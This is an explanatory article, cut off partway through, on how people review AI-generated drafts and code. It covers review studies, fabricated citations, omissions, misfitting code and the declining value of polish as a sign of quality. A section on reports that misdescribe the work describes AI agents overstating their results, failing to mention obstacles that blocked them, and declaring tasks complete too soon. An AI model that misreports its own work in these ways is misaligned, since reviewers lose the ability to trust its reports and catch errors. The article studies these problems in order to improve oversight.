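# Reviewing AI-generated drafts and code: surface polish, the expertise to judge, and the loss of skill

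## How people review drafts and code written by AI

Reviewing AI-generated work means examining a document or code produced by an AI system and deciding whether to use, correct or reject it. The practice grew out of older kinds of review. Editors read drafts before publication, managers approve reports before clients see them, and programmers read one another's code before it goes into a product. Much of the material now comes from AI systems, and it looks more finished when reviewers receive it.

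### Drafts, diffs and approvals

Most AI-generated text and code comes from language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to write new text on request. Someone who asks for a market report, or for a function that totals invoices, often gets it within about a minute. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it open and edit a software project's files, run the program, read the error messages and try again. *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes one such product from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that researches a project, plans a change and makes it on a separate copy of the code while the developer does something else. An *artifact* is the finished-looking product of any such system, whether a report or a code change.

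A coding agent usually submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that waits for review before it is merged into the shared codebase. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists what a reviewer sees: a description and discussion, the history of the edits, the results of automated checks, and the *diff*, which marks the lines that the change adds or removes. If a developer raises a shop's discount from 10 to 15 percent, the diff shows the old line and the new one, but not the thousands of unchanged lines that use the discount, and the problem may be in one of those. The automated checks usually include a *test suite*, a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A green tick means that every test passed, but cases for which nobody wrote a test remain unchecked.

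In a published chapter on its own practice, Google defines code review as review by someone other than the code's author. The author uploads a change with a description and sends it to one or more colleagues, who comment on the diff. The author then revises and uploads it again as often as necessary. The change can enter the codebase only after a reviewer marks it "looks good to me".

Editors and managers review drafts in much the same way, but with fewer tools. They read the text, check its claims against the sources if there is time, consider whether it answers the question that was asked, and then send back comments or approve it. They rarely have a diff, since the whole document is new, and no test suite can check a legal memo. Most organisations also keep no public record of who read what, so the large counts of how people review AI work all concern code.

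### What review is for

The most obvious purpose of review is to find faults. The most important faults are *substantive defects*, which lie in what a draft or piece of code says, does or leaves out, rather than in how it reads. Formal code review began as a way to find them. In 1976 Michael Fagan introduced inspections at IBM, with trained moderators, checklists and face-to-face meetings, and reported that they could catch up to 80% of errors before testing began (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*). Inspections were slow and costly, and over the following decades most teams replaced them with lighter reviews, now done through comments on pull requests.

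The lighter form of review finds fewer deep faults than its users hope. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and classified 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned a defect, and 65 of those 78 pointed to small logic errors such as a wrong condition. Comments on readability, unused code and better coding practice were twice as common as comments on defects. Counting comments understates the value of the rare one that prevents a serious failure, but the interviews also suggested that reviews find few deep defects. They offered an explanation too, which is that finding a deep defect requires understanding why the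 author made the change, and reviewers named that understanding as their main difficulty.

A second purpose of review is to check that the work suits its intended use. Code can do what its description says and still be wrong for the codebase, just as a memo can be accurate and fail to address the client's question. To judge suitability, a reviewer needs a *specification*, a written or unwritten account of what the work is supposed to achieve. Google's rules treat suitability as a separate decision. One engineer confirms that the code is correct and comprehensible. An owner of that part of the codebase confirms that the change belongs there and that the team can maintain it. Someone with a company qualification in the programming language confirms that the code follows the house style. One person often fills all three roles.

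Review also spreads knowledge. The reviewer learns what changed and why, the author learns from the comments, and at least two people can then repair that part of the system. All but one of the developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed gave learning as a reason to review. Google puts more weight on whether other engineers can understand a change over time than on whether it works at the time, because people will read the code dozens or even thousands of times after it is written.

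Finally, approval assigns responsibility. A person who signs a report or writes "looks good to me" on a code change shows everyone else that they are willing to be held accountable for it. This is awkward when the work is AI-generated, because the system that wrote it cannot be held accountable.

### Cheap writing, slow reading

Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review long kept pace with production because writing code was slow. Experienced engineers could review a change faster than their junior colleagues could produce the next one, and the team learned how the system fitted together along the way. An agent now writes a thousand tidy lines in less time than a person needs to read a page, and people read no faster than before. Kamalı and colleagues write that AI lowers the cost of writing code but raises both the cost of reviewing it and the stakes of the review.

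It is harder to say how much more output has grown than value. Osmani cites figures from GitClear, a firm that sells software analytics, showing that daily users of AI produce about four times the raw output of non-users but only about 12% more than they did a year earlier. He interprets this as four times the code for a tenth more value. But the two figures have different baselines, and heavy users may have been more productive to begin with, as GitClear partly concedes, so the true ratio is probably smaller. Osmani also warns that much of the available data comes from companies that sell review tools.

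Reviewers of AI-written code have to cope with its volume and also reconstruct its intent. When a colleague writes a change, the colleague knows the reasons for it and the reviewer can ask. An agent may work through alternatives at length, but its tools usually discard that reasoning once the diff exists, and the reasoning covers how to carry out the task, not whether anyone should have set it. One developer whom Osmani quotes described being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". A manager who receives a forty-page AI-written report from a subordinate who has skimmed it is in the same position. The report's *surface polish* (the clean grammar, formatting and confident tone that a reader can see without checking anything) makes the manager's review harder still.

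Some engineers conclude that people should stop reading the code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, partly on the grounds that inspection never did what its defenders suppose. It cites Bacchelli and Bird, as well as a study of Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues that found reviews there mostly missed deep logic errors and were useful because they spread knowledge and made code easier to maintain. This is a somewhat persuasive argument against relying on people to catch bugs, but a weaker one for removing people from review, because a team loses that shared knowledge when nobody on it reads the changes.

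### The Carnegie Mellon study

In July 2026, four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published the fullest attempt to sort out these positions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents a causal theory of how coding agents change review, based on what practitioners had written in public. The researchers collected 38,709 documents, including 31,079 Reddit discussion threads; the rest were blog posts and other articles. They used a language model to discard those not really about code review. From the roughly 9,100 relevant documents dated 2025 or 2026, they drew a random sample of 3,100.

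Language models then labelled the sample passage by passage and attached a verbatim quotation to every label. Three models worked in parallel, one with neutral instructions, one instructed to look for ways AI might erode review, and one instructed to look for ways AI might strengthen it, so that neither view would dominate by default. They produced 4,838 labels. The researchers also tried to automate the next step, but most of the roughly 15,000 causal statements this produced were shallow or redundant. They then did that step largely by hand, merging the labels into 26 concepts, drawing 67 relationships between them, and checking the quotations for supporting and contradicting evidence.

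Most paths in the resulting diagram run through two concepts, *scrutiny* and the reviewer's skill. Scrutiny is the attention and checking a reviewer gives an artifact, which Agarwal and colleagues call review depth. Skill, on their account, depends partly on continued practice. Their central claim is that the expertise of a team's reviewers and the way the team organises review, rather than AI itself, determine whether software gets better or worse. The method limits what they can establish, because the documents record what practitioners believe, some of the writers had products to promote, and a language model may have written some of the posts. Agarwal and colleagues therefore present the theory as propositions to test, none of which they have confirmed.

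The researchers turned to theory because they could get no further with their own measurements. They had sampled 3,000 public GitHub projects that contained pull requests from both agents and people, retrieved 2,860 of them, and traced more than 2.5 million pull requests up to February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests that had received no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, which looked reassuring. The share for human pull requests held steady at about 14%.

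Who did the reviewing is a different matter. For each project, Agarwal and colleagues worked out which people had taken part in the review of its merged pull requests, and then averaged the shares across projects:

| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
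| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The first row is higher than the 12% and 14% above because it covers the whole period and gives a small project the same weight as a huge one.)

The 40.1% of agent pull requests reviewed only by the developer who invoked the agent can support opposite conclusions, depending on who counts as the author. If the agent is a tool, like a text editor, then the developer is the author, and someone other than the author reviewed only about 25% of agent pull requests, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent is the author, then the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the share of agent pull requests with independent review rises to about 65%. The data don't show which interpretation is right. Smaller choices about how to count also affect the picture. When only pull requests reviewed by a person are included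 and the results are grouped by project and month, about half of the project-months contain no case in which the author was the sole reviewer.

GitHub's rules treat its coding agent as a tool. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who asks the agent for a change can approve it, but that approval does not count toward the number a project requires. This fits the purpose of independent review, since the person who made the request is badly placed to notice that it was mistaken. Since September 2026, however, administrators have been able to let GitHub's AI reviewer give approvals that do count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default. If a project turns it on and requires only one approval, a developer's change can be merged without a second person reading it.

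The evidence is mixed on whether human oversight is getting stronger or weaker. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines became 22% rarer from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Yu and colleagues suspect habituation, though they cannot rule out that the agents' code improved. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as the opposite of their own trend, a fall in the share of unreviewed merges, but the two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anybody reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured what regular reviewers did during a review, and more changes can get a review while each review becomes less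 thorough. The periods also barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, about when the share of unreviewed merges began to fall.

The choice of comparison group can affect the result as much as the choice of measure. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of all agent pull requests in its data had no review. But in projects that also had human pull requests, agents' pull requests were reviewed slightly more often than people's, 71% against 65%. AI systems were the only reviewers for 58% of the reviewed agent pull requests. About a quarter of the comments people left on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix something, compared with under 2% on human pull requests.

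People are not always more lenient with AI. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests that AI agents and humans submitted to the same project maintainers. Someone other than the submitter reviewed or commented on 89% of the agents' requests and 95% of the humans', but approved only 35% of the agents' requests, compared with 53% of the humans'. In one project, the same code deletion went through under a human's name but stalled under a bot's. A lower approval rate therefore does not necessarily mean that reviewers found worse code.

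All of these studies measure visible signs of review, such as comments, approvals and the hours before a merge. A reviewer who reads closely and finds nothing leaves the same record as one who glances and approves. Judging whether review works therefore requires knowing what was wrong with the draft or code beforehand. That raises three questions: which defects reviewers of AI-generated work miss and why, what reviewers need to know to catch those defects, and whether that ability lasts, or forms at all, once AI does much of the work through which people used to acquire it.

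## Defects that a surface reading does not reveal

A spelling mistake shows on the page. The more serious defects in AI-generated work usually don't, because a reviewer can notice them only by comparing the page with something else. They differ in what that something else is:

| Defect | What a reviewer must look at to see it |
|---|---|
| A false detail that looks right | The source or record behind the detail |
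| An omission | A list, on paper or in the reviewer's head, of what belongs there |
| An answer to the wrong question | The request, and the situation that led to it |
| Code that duplicates existing code or breaks an unwritten rule | The rest of the codebase |
| A report that misdescribes the work | The work itself, or a rerun of it |

One artifact can have several of these defects at once.

### False details that look right

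Maxim Topaz, who leads a team at Columbia University that develops AI for healthcare, routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers. One of these tools inserted a reference to a study that does not exist, according to the Fortune article *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026). Topaz learned of it when the journal asked him about the reference. He then set out to find how common the problem was in medicine.

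In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) scanned about 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. They took the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, a catalogue number for medical articles, and compared the article listed under each number with the one the paper claimed to cite. They used a language model to set aside mismatches that were only formatting errors. Their system then searched four databases for the remaining titles and counted a reference as fabricated if none of them contained it. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The rate had risen to one in 458 by 2025, and among papers from early 2026 (January and most of February) it was one in 277.

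Invented references look real because they have the right format, plausible dates and the names of real researchers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a 2025 paper on a surgical technique. Topaz's team checked 30 of its references and found that 60% were fabricated, each tailored to the paper's narrow topic. That paper was unusual, since 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. Such small numbers suggest carelessness more often than fraud, and they also make spot checks ineffective. If one reference in forty is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

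The figure of one in 277 is probably too low, because the audit left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, and an invented article will seldom have one. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of references that matched nothing in the main scholarly databases, then subtracted the share that matched nothing before language models came into wide use. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of working papers in social science and law. At about 51 references per paper, the PubMed Central figure comes to roughly 14 invented references per hundred papers, while Topaz and colleagues' rate for late 2025 is about one per two hundred. Zhao and colleagues' method can't identify which references are invented, and it may pick up other changes in what people cite, but a gap of that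 size is hard to explain unless the Lancet audit missed a great many invented references.

Expert readers miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references had survived peer review and editing. Inaccurate AI-generated content also appears in court cases. Bove reports that legal analyst Damien Charlotin has catalogued 1,459 legal decisions involving such content, and that new cases have risen from two or three a month to about five a day.

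Still, an invented reference is the easiest false detail to expose, because a search can show that it doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues think papers more often cite a real source for a claim it does not make, which a reviewer can discover only by reading the source. Other false details can't be checked against any public record. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that write clinical notes from speech, mentions one that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Only someone who heard the instruction, or who knows how orthodontists use facemasks, would notice the error.

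People make mistakes with references too. About one in four references in medical journals contains an error, according to systematic reviews cited by CIDRAP. Most of those errors, such as a wrong page number, still let the reader find a real study.

### What is missing

An omission leaves no text for the reader to question. The largest study of omissions in AI drafts, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Dartmouth College, July 2026), draws on 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system whose online portal uses AI to draft replies to patients' messages. To establish what a good reply contains, the researchers had clinicians read a patient's message and chart and write each element of the response in its own box. They then built a tool that compares AI drafts with clinicians' replies and estimates how much editing a draft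 would need.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that the AI drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and did not ask follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was worried about constant nausea. The draft said that the medication might require her to adjust her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

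The draft's sentence about diet may well be true, and a reviewer who checked every statement in the draft could have approved it. But the draft left out a question that it should have included. To notice the omission, the physician had to think about the patient rather than the draft, and to know that nausea in a 32-year-old woman has a common cause that the draft did not address.

The study is an imperfect measure of defects because it treats distance from a clinician's reply as a fault, though two good doctors would also write different replies. The team has also not yet measured how long doctors spend on editing. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, says colleagues report that the drafts save them about 25% of their time on short messages, but that a doctor who has to change three quarters of a draft might do better to write the reply from scratch. Adapting the models to the way individual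 physicians write improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%.

AI-written notes of medical consultations leave out relevant content more often than they invent it. According to rates cited by O'Kane and colleagues, 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained something invented, while the notes left out relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Reviewers judged that 44% of the inventions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. That is about 0.6 serious inventions per hundred sentences of notes and 0.6 serious omissions per hundred sentences of transcript. Because a transcript is usually much longer than the note, serious omissions are probably more common. Simulation studies in the same review suggest that omissions are also harder for clinicians to catch, because they have to notice that something is missing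 instead of correcting something on the page.

In direct comparisons, AI systems left less out of clinical notes than clinicians did, but they added more irrelevant and invented material. O'Kane and colleagues report that, in nursing, 50.5% of the patient problems staff discussed aloud never reached the written record. A hospital that replaces clinicians' own notes with AI drafts may therefore get fewer omissions but more false details, and its reviewers would need to change what they look for.

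### Answers to the wrong question

A draft can be accurate and complete and still resolve an issue that nobody raised. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the written parts of the 2025 qualifying exam for adjudicators at Poland's National Appeal Chamber, or National Board of Appeal, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models had the same time limits as human candidates and could search legislation and earlier rulings. The researchers submitted the models' first attempts. In the practical part, a candidate reads the facts of a case and drafts a judgment. The official jury marks it out of 100, and a pass requires 50 points and no fundamental errors.

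| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik (a small Polish model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury's total, out of 100 | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Jury's mark for use of legal provisions, out of 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jury's mark for language and style, out of 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Total from an AI examiner, out of 100 | 88 | 90 | 85 |

Karp and colleagues report that the models' judgments at first appeared formally correct and legally valid, even to the jury. On a closer reading, the jury found that GPT-4.1 had failed to distinguish the content of a bid from its supporting documents, and had therefore analysed a problem that the facts did not raise. Bielik had confused a ban on supplementing documents with the question of whether the bid met the requirements. Claude reached a largely correct outcome, so a reader who checked only its conclusion would have missed its flawed reasoning and its citations of articles of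 law that do not exist.

The AI examiner, GPT-4o, had the official criteria and a correct legal analysis to compare the judgments with. It still gave each of the three judgments 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions, while the jury gave them none. It agreed with the jury fairly well on style.

The exam covered one case and three scripts, and the models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems would achieve. Karp and colleagues also report the jury's first impression as an observation, not a measurement. The exam is more informative about reviewing than about AI, because the jury members were specialists in the subject and still had to work out for themselves what the dispute was about before they could see that a fluent judgment had missed it.

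Newer systems make the same kind of mistake on larger tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to pursue the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers rejected both papers the agents produced. One recurring problem was *instruction drift*, in which an agent's work gradually departs from its instructions. Reviewers who see a working system and a finished paper can easily miss this drift if they do not go back to the original request.

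### Code that works but does not fit

A codebase has many rules that nobody has written down, and code can break one of them without containing a visible error. Suppose that an online shop's checkout page calls a function named `invoice_total`, which does not exist yet, and a developer asks an agent to write it. The agent submits this:

```python
def invoice_total(items, discount=0):
    """Return the invoice total after a percentage discount."""
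    subtotal = sum(item.price * item.quantity for item in items)
    reduction = subtotal * discount / 100
    return round(subtotal - reduction, 2)
```

The first line names the function and its two inputs, the items bought and a discount that defaults to zero. The second describes the result in English. The third multiplies each item's price by its quantity and adds up the results. The fourth calculates the reduction, so a discount of 15 on a $200 order gives 200 × 15 / 100 = $30. The last line subtracts the reduction, rounds to the nearest cent and returns $170. The names are clear and the arithmetic is right. The agent has also written a test with these numbers, and it passes.

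The checkout page is not part of the diff, because the agent did not change it. It contains this line:

```python
total = invoice_total(order.items, customer.discount)
```

The shop stores a 15 percent discount as 0.15, so the function calculates a reduction of 200 × 0.15 / 100 = $0.30. The code runs without crashing, and the customer pays $199.70. A reviewer could not find the fault by reading the five lines alone, because it lies in the relation between the function and the code that calls it. Unless they already knew how the shop stores discounts, they would have to open the checkout page and look it up.

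A shop like this probably has a function somewhere that applies discounts correctly, and an agent that reused it would have avoided the problem. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated whether agents rewrite existing code more than people do. They compared 3,858 pull requests by agents and people to popular Python projects. The two groups scored about the same on the usual measures of code quality. Agents added 23.8 lines on average and people added 23.0. Only 11 of more than 22,000 file changes were complex enough to count as high-risk, and people wrote six of those. People deleted more lines, 25.5 on average against 16.6 for agents, though only the gap in deleted multi-line text was statistically significant.

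Duplication is harder to measure, because agents seldom copy code word for word. They tend to write the same logic again with different names and structure, which a text search would miss. Huang and colleagues therefore used a model that converts each function into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that functions with similar behaviour get similar vectors. They compared every function that a pull request added with every function that the project already had, and kept the highest similarity:

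score = max over new functions *f* and existing functions *g* of cos(v(*f*), v(*g*))

Here v(*f*) is the vector for *f*, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers excluded functions that a change had only moved or renamed. The calculation is slow, so they ran it on 617 pull requests from one project, crewAI. The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, a ratio of 1.87. Most of the difference was among moderately similar functions.

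The 29% figure is a similarity score based only on the closest match in each pull request, not the share of the agents' code that was redundant. The score also tends to rise with the number of functions a change adds, so an agent that splits its work into many small functions would score higher without duplicating more. Agents' additions to one busy project did resemble its existing code more than people's additions did, but how much of this was needless duplication is uncertain.

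Huang and colleagues then asked whether reviewers had noticed. They removed comments by bots and ran the rest through a program that sorts text by emotion. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's, which were more often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. Huang and colleagues conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so they let the redundancy through.

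The tone of the comments does not show that the code misled anyone. The researchers measured redundancy in one project and tone across all of them, and did not compare comments on redundant changes with comments on other changes. People also have little reason to be angry with a program. Duma and colleagues found that some of the comments people leave on agents' pull requests are instructions to an agent, which would tend to sound neutral. Reviewers can also reject a change calmly, and *Merged, Not Measured* found that maintainers approved agents' requests less often than people's. A direct test would take changes with known duplicates and count how many reviewers point them out.

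Requests for code seldom spell out security requirements either. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and tested thirteen current models. On a set of tasks from real projects, leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure about four times in ten. For example, a function that builds a web page from a customer's name can be tidy and handle every ordinary name correctly, yet still let an attacker run a program by typing its code into the name field. To catch this, the reviewer has to consider how an attacker might use the function, even if the request never mentioned attackers.

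### Reports that misdescribe the work

An agent usually delivers its work with a summary, and a busy reviewer may read little else. The summary can be wrong even when each number in it is accurate.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether AI models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that they had never seen. In the human technique, self-distillation policy optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the models' best effort achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models overstated these results in their write-ups. Epoch could recognise the exaggeration partly because it knew what the human technique had achieved. A manager reading about a new idea has no known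 result to compare it with, and would have to rerun the experiments or find someone who knows how large an improvement to expect in that area.

A report can also mislead by leaving out a difficulty. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If an agent comparing this quarter's sales with the last cannot find the earlier file and estimates the figures without saying so, its report will look the same as one based on the file. OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

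Early testers complained that the same models sometimes declared a task complete too soon, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI believes some of these testers missed its last-minute improvements.

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research, argue that a confident wrong number is worse than honest uncertainty because "nobody downstream can tell the difference". People also exaggerate results and keep quiet about obstacles, but a manager can ask a colleague whether they opened a file, and over the years learns whose word to trust. With an agent, the better check is the log of its actions, if the reviewer can access it and knows how to read it.

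### How the mix changes as models improve

Models invent references much less often than they used to. Walters and Wilder, cited in *AI-assisted peer review*, found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* asked about orthopaedic guidelines and found that 7.13% of 2,736 references were fabricated. The three figures come from different fields and prompts, so they are only a rough guide to the trend.

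Errors in references to real works have been more persistent. Only 49.34% of ChatGPT-5's references were correct in every detail. The most common error, a wrong PubMed identifier, affected 37% of them. A wrong identifier can be more deceptive than a missing one, because a reviewer who clicks the link and sees a journal page may not check further. In an experiment with GPT-4o, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that 64% of the identifiers attached to invented references led to real but unrelated articles.

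Some systems avoid false references by being vague. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, researchers questioned five systems about a childhood operation. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, gave 47 references, all of them real. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 40 and invented none, but 34 were general mentions of guidelines with no details to look up. Counting only fabrications would miss this difference.

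Invented references can become more common even if AI models invent them less often, because far more people now use AI to write. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign that the rise in invented references in scientific papers was levelling off by the end of their data in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, reports that the number at one annual conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

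AI-generated code that simply fails is becoming rarer, at least on tasks with good tests. According to Kadam, the best system solved 97% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, by September 2026. Among the thirteen models that Kadam tested, the more capable ones also wrote more secure and more maintainable code, but not more efficient code.

A search engine or a test suite can find an invented reference or a crash. They are much less useful for finding a missing question about pregnancy, a discount in the wrong units or a judgment on the wrong issue. As invented references and crashes become rarer, the defects that remain in a typical draft or program will probably be ones that take knowledge of the subject to find, even if there are fewer defects overall.

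AI output may also be good enough if it has fewer defects than a person's work would. One study that Kadam cites gave GitHub's Copilot the situations in which human programmers had introduced security flaws. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than it wrote the corrected version, but it did not always repeat the programmers' mistake. This comparison favours Copilot, because a person had failed in every situation tested. A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same new tasks and have reviewers look for the same defects in both, without knowing who wrote what.

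## Surface polish: what it used to signal and how it changes a review

A reviewer sees how a draft looks before finding out whether it is right. *Surface polish* includes clean grammar, neat formatting, a confident tone, idiomatic style and an appearance of completeness. In code it includes clear names, consistent layout and tidy comments. The invoice function that overcharged the shop's customer had all of these.

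Polish differs from readability, which is how easily a reader understands a text, though the two are easy to confuse. The usual formulas estimate readability from the length of words and sentences. An AI tool can make a text more polished but less readable by replacing plain words with long professional ones.

Polish does not guarantee that a text will be persuasive, meaning that it changes what people believe or do. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read texts about artificial sweeteners that AI systems had passed from one to another. They rated these versions as more credible and convincing than the originals, whether the original was cautious or assertive, but their intentions did not shift to match. Rewriting a text also doesn't change its author's reputation, which comes from earlier work.

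### Polish as evidence of care

Before AI could write, a reader had some reason to take polish as a hint about substance. The economist Michael Spence described the general logic in 1973. A signal is informative if people who have the quality in question find it cheaper to send than people who lack it. Applied to documents, the argument runs as follows:

1. Polishing a document took time and skill.
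2. Authors who had taken care over the substance were more likely to polish as well.
3. A polished document was therefore less likely to contain a serious flaw.
4. AI now polishes any document at almost no cost.
5. Polish therefore no longer tells a reader anything about flaws.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much is at stake:

P(flawed | polished) = P(polished | flawed) × P(flawed) / P(polished)

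Suppose human authors write 1,000 documents, 300 of which have a serious flaw, and they polish 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. Suppose AI writes the same mix but polishes 98% of both groups.

| | Human authors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and polished | 560 | 686 |
| Flawed and polished | 90 | 294 |
| Flawed share of polished documents | 14% | 30% |
| Flawed share of unpolished documents | 60% | 30% |

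A reviewer who reads the AI documents with habits formed on the human ones expects 14% of the polished documents to be flawed, but more than twice that share are. If half the documents come from each source and nobody knows which is which, about 24% of the polished ones are flawed.

The example uses the same overall share of flawed work, 30%, for people and AI, but the actual shares may well differ. If only 10% of AI documents had a serious flaw, a polished AI document would be safer than a polished human one, but the polish would still not help the reviewer find the flawed 10%.

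Some of the best evidence that writing worked as a signal comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to score how closely each proposal for a coding job fitted the job description, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models spread, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Higher scores went with more effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. After language models came into wide use, the score no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, higher scores went with less effort.

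Tailoring a proposal differs somewhat from polishing it, because the applicant has to read the job description to tailor it. The Freelancer data therefore support the general point about writing that takes effort better than the narrower one about grammar and formatting.

The extent of the harm is less clear. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market without any written signal and found that employers would hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site in the months after the writing tool arrived in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and the freelancer's reputation score rose by 22%. Yet they found no change in overall hiring or job completion. Employers seem to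 have coped, at least for those few months, by relying more on evidence that was harder to fake. This probably favours established freelancers over newcomers.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. They built a detector for abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and used sentence and word length to measure how complex the writing was. Among papers from 2023 onwards with no sign of AI, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication, but among AI-assisted papers it went with a lower one. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

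In the Bayes example, AI polish carries no information, whereas here elaborate writing had become a bad sign. Authors with weak results may have left more of the writing to AI. The detector may also have contributed, because it tends to miss heavily edited AI text, so the papers it flags probably come disproportionately from people who edited little. Either way, the finding counts against the idea that impressive prose fools experts, because expert referees marked these papers down.

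The weakest step in the argument is the last one. Cheap polish becomes worthless only if AI helps careful and careless authors about equally. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model a pitch, such as a cover letter or business plan, as a sum:

quality of pitch = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

The reader sees only the quality of the pitch and has to infer the author's expertise from it. The average squared error of that inference is (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between pitch quality and expertise, and σ² is the variance of expertise among authors. If AI helps novices slightly more than experts, pitches become more alike, ρ falls and the reader makes bigger mistakes. If it helps experts much more, ρ rises and the reader judges expertise better than before. The reader also does better if AI helps novices so much more than experts that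 an impressive pitch suggests a less expert author.

Cowgill and colleagues then had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and asked employers and investors to judge the writers' expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9%, so the pitches lost some of their value as evidence, but far from all of it. Evaluators made fewer errors about writers from non-English-speaking countries, because ChatGPT helped the experts among them more than the non-experts. Poor English had perhaps been hiding the experts' knowledge. In terms of the Bayes example, suppose people writing in a second language polish 40% of their sound work and 30% of their flawed work without AI, and 95% and 50% with it. The flawed share of their polished documents then falls from 24% to 18%.

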